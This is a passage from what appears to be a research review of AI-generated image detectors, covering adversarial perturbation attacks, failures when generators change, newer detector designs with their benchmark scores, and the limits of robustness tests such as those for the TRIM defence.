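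Perturbations roughly ten times smaller than those that fool ImageNet classifiers were enough to fool the detector. Getting half of the photographs classified as generated required changing just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% to get half of the generated images classified as real. The sink class would explain this difference, because an attack only has to hide the generator's trace to make an image "real", but has to add one to make a photograph "generated".

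### Which failure matters more

Recent evidence suggests that changing the generator is enough to make detectors miss most generated images. Ding and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both saw this happen without adding a perturbation. Carlini and Farid pointed out that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who just wants a convincing profile picture needs an average of ten uploads to get one through. If the detector catches only 9.4%, the average is 1.1.

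No benchmark here compares the two failures on the same images, and the ranking could change. Retraining repairs the first failure for a while, as the jump to 84.8% shows, but I see no reason to expect it to repair the second. A perturbation is therefore more useful to a forger who faces an up-to-date detector. *RAID* (2025) tested seven recent detectors on adversarial images designed to transfer and concluded that detection isn't reliable enough for widespread use without adversarial robustness.

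### What newer detectors changed

Most of the newer work tries to stop the detector from relying on one generator's traces. Ding and colleagues' detector combines fixed filters for texture, colour and resampling with spectral statistics. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes detectors' failures to training data that covers too little of what generators can produce. It uses the detector to steer a generator towards realistic images near the detector's decision boundary, then adds those images to the training data. This resembles GAN training, except that the goal is a better detector rather than a better generator.

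Some detectors perform well. One in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), trained only on ProGAN, averaged 97.3% on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark, although the generators in that benchmark are old. FOX, from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had a mean AUC of 0.934 on 14 recent generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Veo 3, compared with 0.888 for the best other detector trained on the same data. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these figures can't be compared with the accuracies on AIGI-26, but they are good evidence that new generators still leave detectable traces.

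Tests against an adaptive attack are much rarer. Ojha and colleagues tested blurring and JPEG compression, and *RAID* notes that researchers often don't investigate adversarial robustness at all. An exception is *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025), which attacked several detectors with and without a defence called TRIM. Under PGD at 1/255 on ProGAN data, Wang and colleagues' detector scored 0% without TRIM and 92.1% with it. Ojha and colleagues' detector scored 0.4% and 91.2%, so its frozen features gave almost no protection without TRIM. On GenImage, a collection with newer generators, the two detectors scored 73.3% and 57.8% with TRIM.

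The attacks were meant to be adaptive, but the team that built the defence also chose them, and defences tested this way have often failed when others attacked them. The budget of 1/255 is also a quarter of the 4/255 common on ImageNet, so the scores don't show how TRIM would do at the larger budget.
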